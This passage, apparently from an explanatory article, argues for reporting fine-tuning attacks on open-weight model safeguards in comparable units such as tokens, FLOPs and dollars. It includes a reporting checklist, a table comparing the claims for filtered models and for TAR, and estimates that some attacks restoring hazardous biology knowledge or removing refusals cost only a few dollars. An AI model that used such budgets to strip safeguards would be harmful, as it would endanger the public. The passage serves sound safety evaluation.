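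An average over the attack can also hide how dangerous the final model is. Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout. One has a safety of 0.7 for the first half of the attack and 0.3 for the second, while the other stays at 0.5. Both score 0.30, but an attacker who trains to the end gets a more dangerous model from the first. The integral is therefore a useful summary when reported with the curve, but a poor substitute for it.

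### The minimum statement

A claim with all of the following would let another team repeat the attack and convert its budget into other units:

| What to state | Why |
|---|---|
| Model and number of parameters | The size determines the FLOPs per token and the memory an attacker needs |
| Kinds of attack covered | A model can withstand full fine-tuning and fail against LoRA |
| Training data and number of unique tokens | The wrong text may teach nothing, and the right text may be the main expense |
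| Steps, batch size, sequence length, learning rate and schedule | Another team needs all five to repeat the run |
| Tokens processed and FLOPs | These allow comparisons across batch sizes and model sizes |
| Hardware, hours, and price with its date | Hours mean little without the chip, and rents can double within a year |
| Number of runs and seeds, including tuning and failures | One run can easily miss an attack that works one time in five |
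| Skill and tools assumed | An attack that took experts months to find may take a beginner a day to repeat |
| Success threshold and capability floor | In the invented example, the choice of threshold alone doubled the cost ratio |
| Result with its spread, including the worst run | An average can hide the run that an attacker would keep |

The second row matters most for attacks that involve no training. These attacks take zero steps, yet *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that they can defeat models trained to resist fine-tuning. A budget in steps therefore applies only to the kinds of attack that the durability claim names.

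Even a thorough test can be useless for comparison if its report omits the attack settings. O'Brien and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues (2025) reported extensive fine-tuning attacks but not the number of examples, batch size or number of steps. Those attacks are therefore missing from O'Brien and colleagues' table of earlier attacks, and readers can't tell from the published account where they would rank.

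An abstract has room for only the most important of the ten items, and the rest can go in a table. The developer in the invented example could write: "The smallest successful fine-tuning attack we found used 8 million tokens, eight times as many as on the undefended model." Because that attack succeeded, 8 million tokens is an upper bound on what an attacker needs.

### Two published claims, rewritten

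The filtered models "resist 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens", and TAR resists "hundreds of steps". Both claims appear below in the longer form, with the later version of TAR. "Missing" marks items absent from both the abstract and the section that describes the attacks, so a reader would have to search the appendices or the code for them.

| Item | Filtered models | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Base model trained for the study, 6.9 billion parameters | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 8 billion parameters |
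| Attacks covered | Full fine-tuning and LoRA | Up to 26 fine-tuning attacks; jailbreaks excluded |
| Data | Hazardous biology, about 152 million unique tokens | Up to 54,258 unique examples; unique tokens missing |
| Settings | About 10,000 steps, batches of 16, up to 2,048 tokens, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵; schedule missing | 500 steps, mostly batches of 64, mostly 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁵, several schedules; sequence length missing |
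| Tokens and FLOPs | 305 million tokens; about 0.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs with LoRA and 1.3 × 10¹⁹ with full fine-tuning (calculated) | 16 to 66 million tokens if sequences have 512 to 2,048; 0.8 to 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs (calculated) |
| Hours and price | About 17 hours on two H200s; $25 to $184 in October 2026 (calculated) | Missing; about $1.50 to $6 at 40% utilization in October 2026 (calculated) |
| Runs | Four; number of tuning runs missing | Three seeds per attack |
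| Skill and tools | Missing | Missing |
| Threshold and floor | Missing; the unfiltered model scores 43.2% | Missing; the undefended model scores 70.5% |
| Result | 34 to 35% before the attack; a curve with the mean and standard deviation afterwards | 28.1% before the attacks, 35.2% on average afterwards |

The calculated figures for TAR are for a typical attack with a batch size of 64. The accuracies in the last two rows can't be compared across columns because the two teams used different sets of questions, though both started from WMDP.

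The threshold is the most serious omission. Tamirisa and colleagues call a safeguard tamper-resistant if its safety score stays high across a broad range of strong attacks, but they don't say how high. An average of 35.2% would be a failure with a threshold of 30% but would look like a success with a threshold of 50%, although an average doesn't show whether every attack failed.

O'Brien and colleagues used the same architecture, attacks and tests for the filtered models and the models with circuit breaking, so the two can be compared without converting units. On average, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning better. This result comes from one model size and four runs, and better attacks could change the size of the gap.

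The attack on the filtered models was larger than a typical attack in the later tests of TAR. It took 20 times as many steps, processed five times as many examples, and used between 5 and 19 times as many tokens. These ratios compare the sizes of the attacks tested and don't show that filtering is 5, 19 or 20 times as durable as TAR, because neither paper reports the smallest successful attack in a form that can be compared with the other's.

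O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR because they considered it compute-intensive and delicate. Another team could, because the unfiltered version of their model is public. The team could apply TAR to that version, tune a separate attack for each model, and plot both models' results on the same questions against attacker budget. A single ratio would then replace most of the table above.

### Can't the attacker just train longer?

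A sceptic could call any finite budget meaningless, because an attacker who has trained for 10,000 steps can easily train for 20,000. Zloczower and colleagues argue similarly that a defender can't win by out-training the attacker, who chooses a budget only after the release. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that a few thousand more steps take very few resources.

This is a good objection to budgets that developers choose for their own convenience, but it is weaker against a budget based on what a particular attacker can spend. Someone with $1,000 could rent an H100 for 365 hours at the October transaction price. At 40% utilization, that is enough to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 12.6 billion tokens, which is 41 times as many as in O'Brien and colleagues' attack and would take about 410,000 steps in their set-up. A developer who claims that a safeguard stops a $1,000 attacker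 has to test it against that much training. Each run would cost about $1,000, which anyone who has just paid to pretrain the model can afford.

Such a long attack would also run short of text. With 152 million unique tokens, it would go through each of them about 80 times, and the eightieth pass is unlikely to teach the model much. Running the attack longer adds steps and processed tokens, but no new text on the subject. When the model lacks the knowledge an attacker wants to restore, a budget in unique tokens is therefore still informative even when a budget in steps no longer is.

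The objection is almost entirely right for refusal. The data is easy to find, the training costs cents or a few dollars, and a tenfold increase would not deter anyone. Whether a tenfold increase makes an attack "sufficiently onerous", as Casper and colleagues put it, depends on the original cost, so a developer should publish the absolute cost even when it is embarrassingly low.

### Are converted figures too precise?

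Step counts are exact, whereas figures for FLOPs, hours and dollars depend on assumptions. The attack on the filtered models could have cost between $25 and $184, so reporting it as $47.31 would imply far too much precision.

But a step count is exact only for the number of updates. It can be off by much more than a factor of seven as a measure of training, because one step may contain 500 times as much text as another. Even a rough conversion to dollars can distinguish two attacks. At 10% utilization and the highest H100 price from October, the larger RepNoise attack would still cost $1.14, far below the $25 minimum for the attack on the filtered models.

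Some of the uncertainty also cancels when two attacks are compared. If both run on the same kind of chip on the same day, the price is the same and the utilization may be similar, which leaves uncertainty about the amount of work. If both used full fine-tuning, the attack on the filtered models took between 4 and 16 times as many FLOPs as a typical 500-step attack on TAR. That whole range comes from not knowing TAR's sequence length, so stating that length with the claim would remove most of the remaining uncertainty.

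Developers can avoid false precision by rounding to one or two figures, giving a range and marking which values they calculated. They should also always publish the raw settings, because a dollar figure from October 2026 will soon be out of date, and readers can calculate a new one from the model size, the number of tokens and the hardware.
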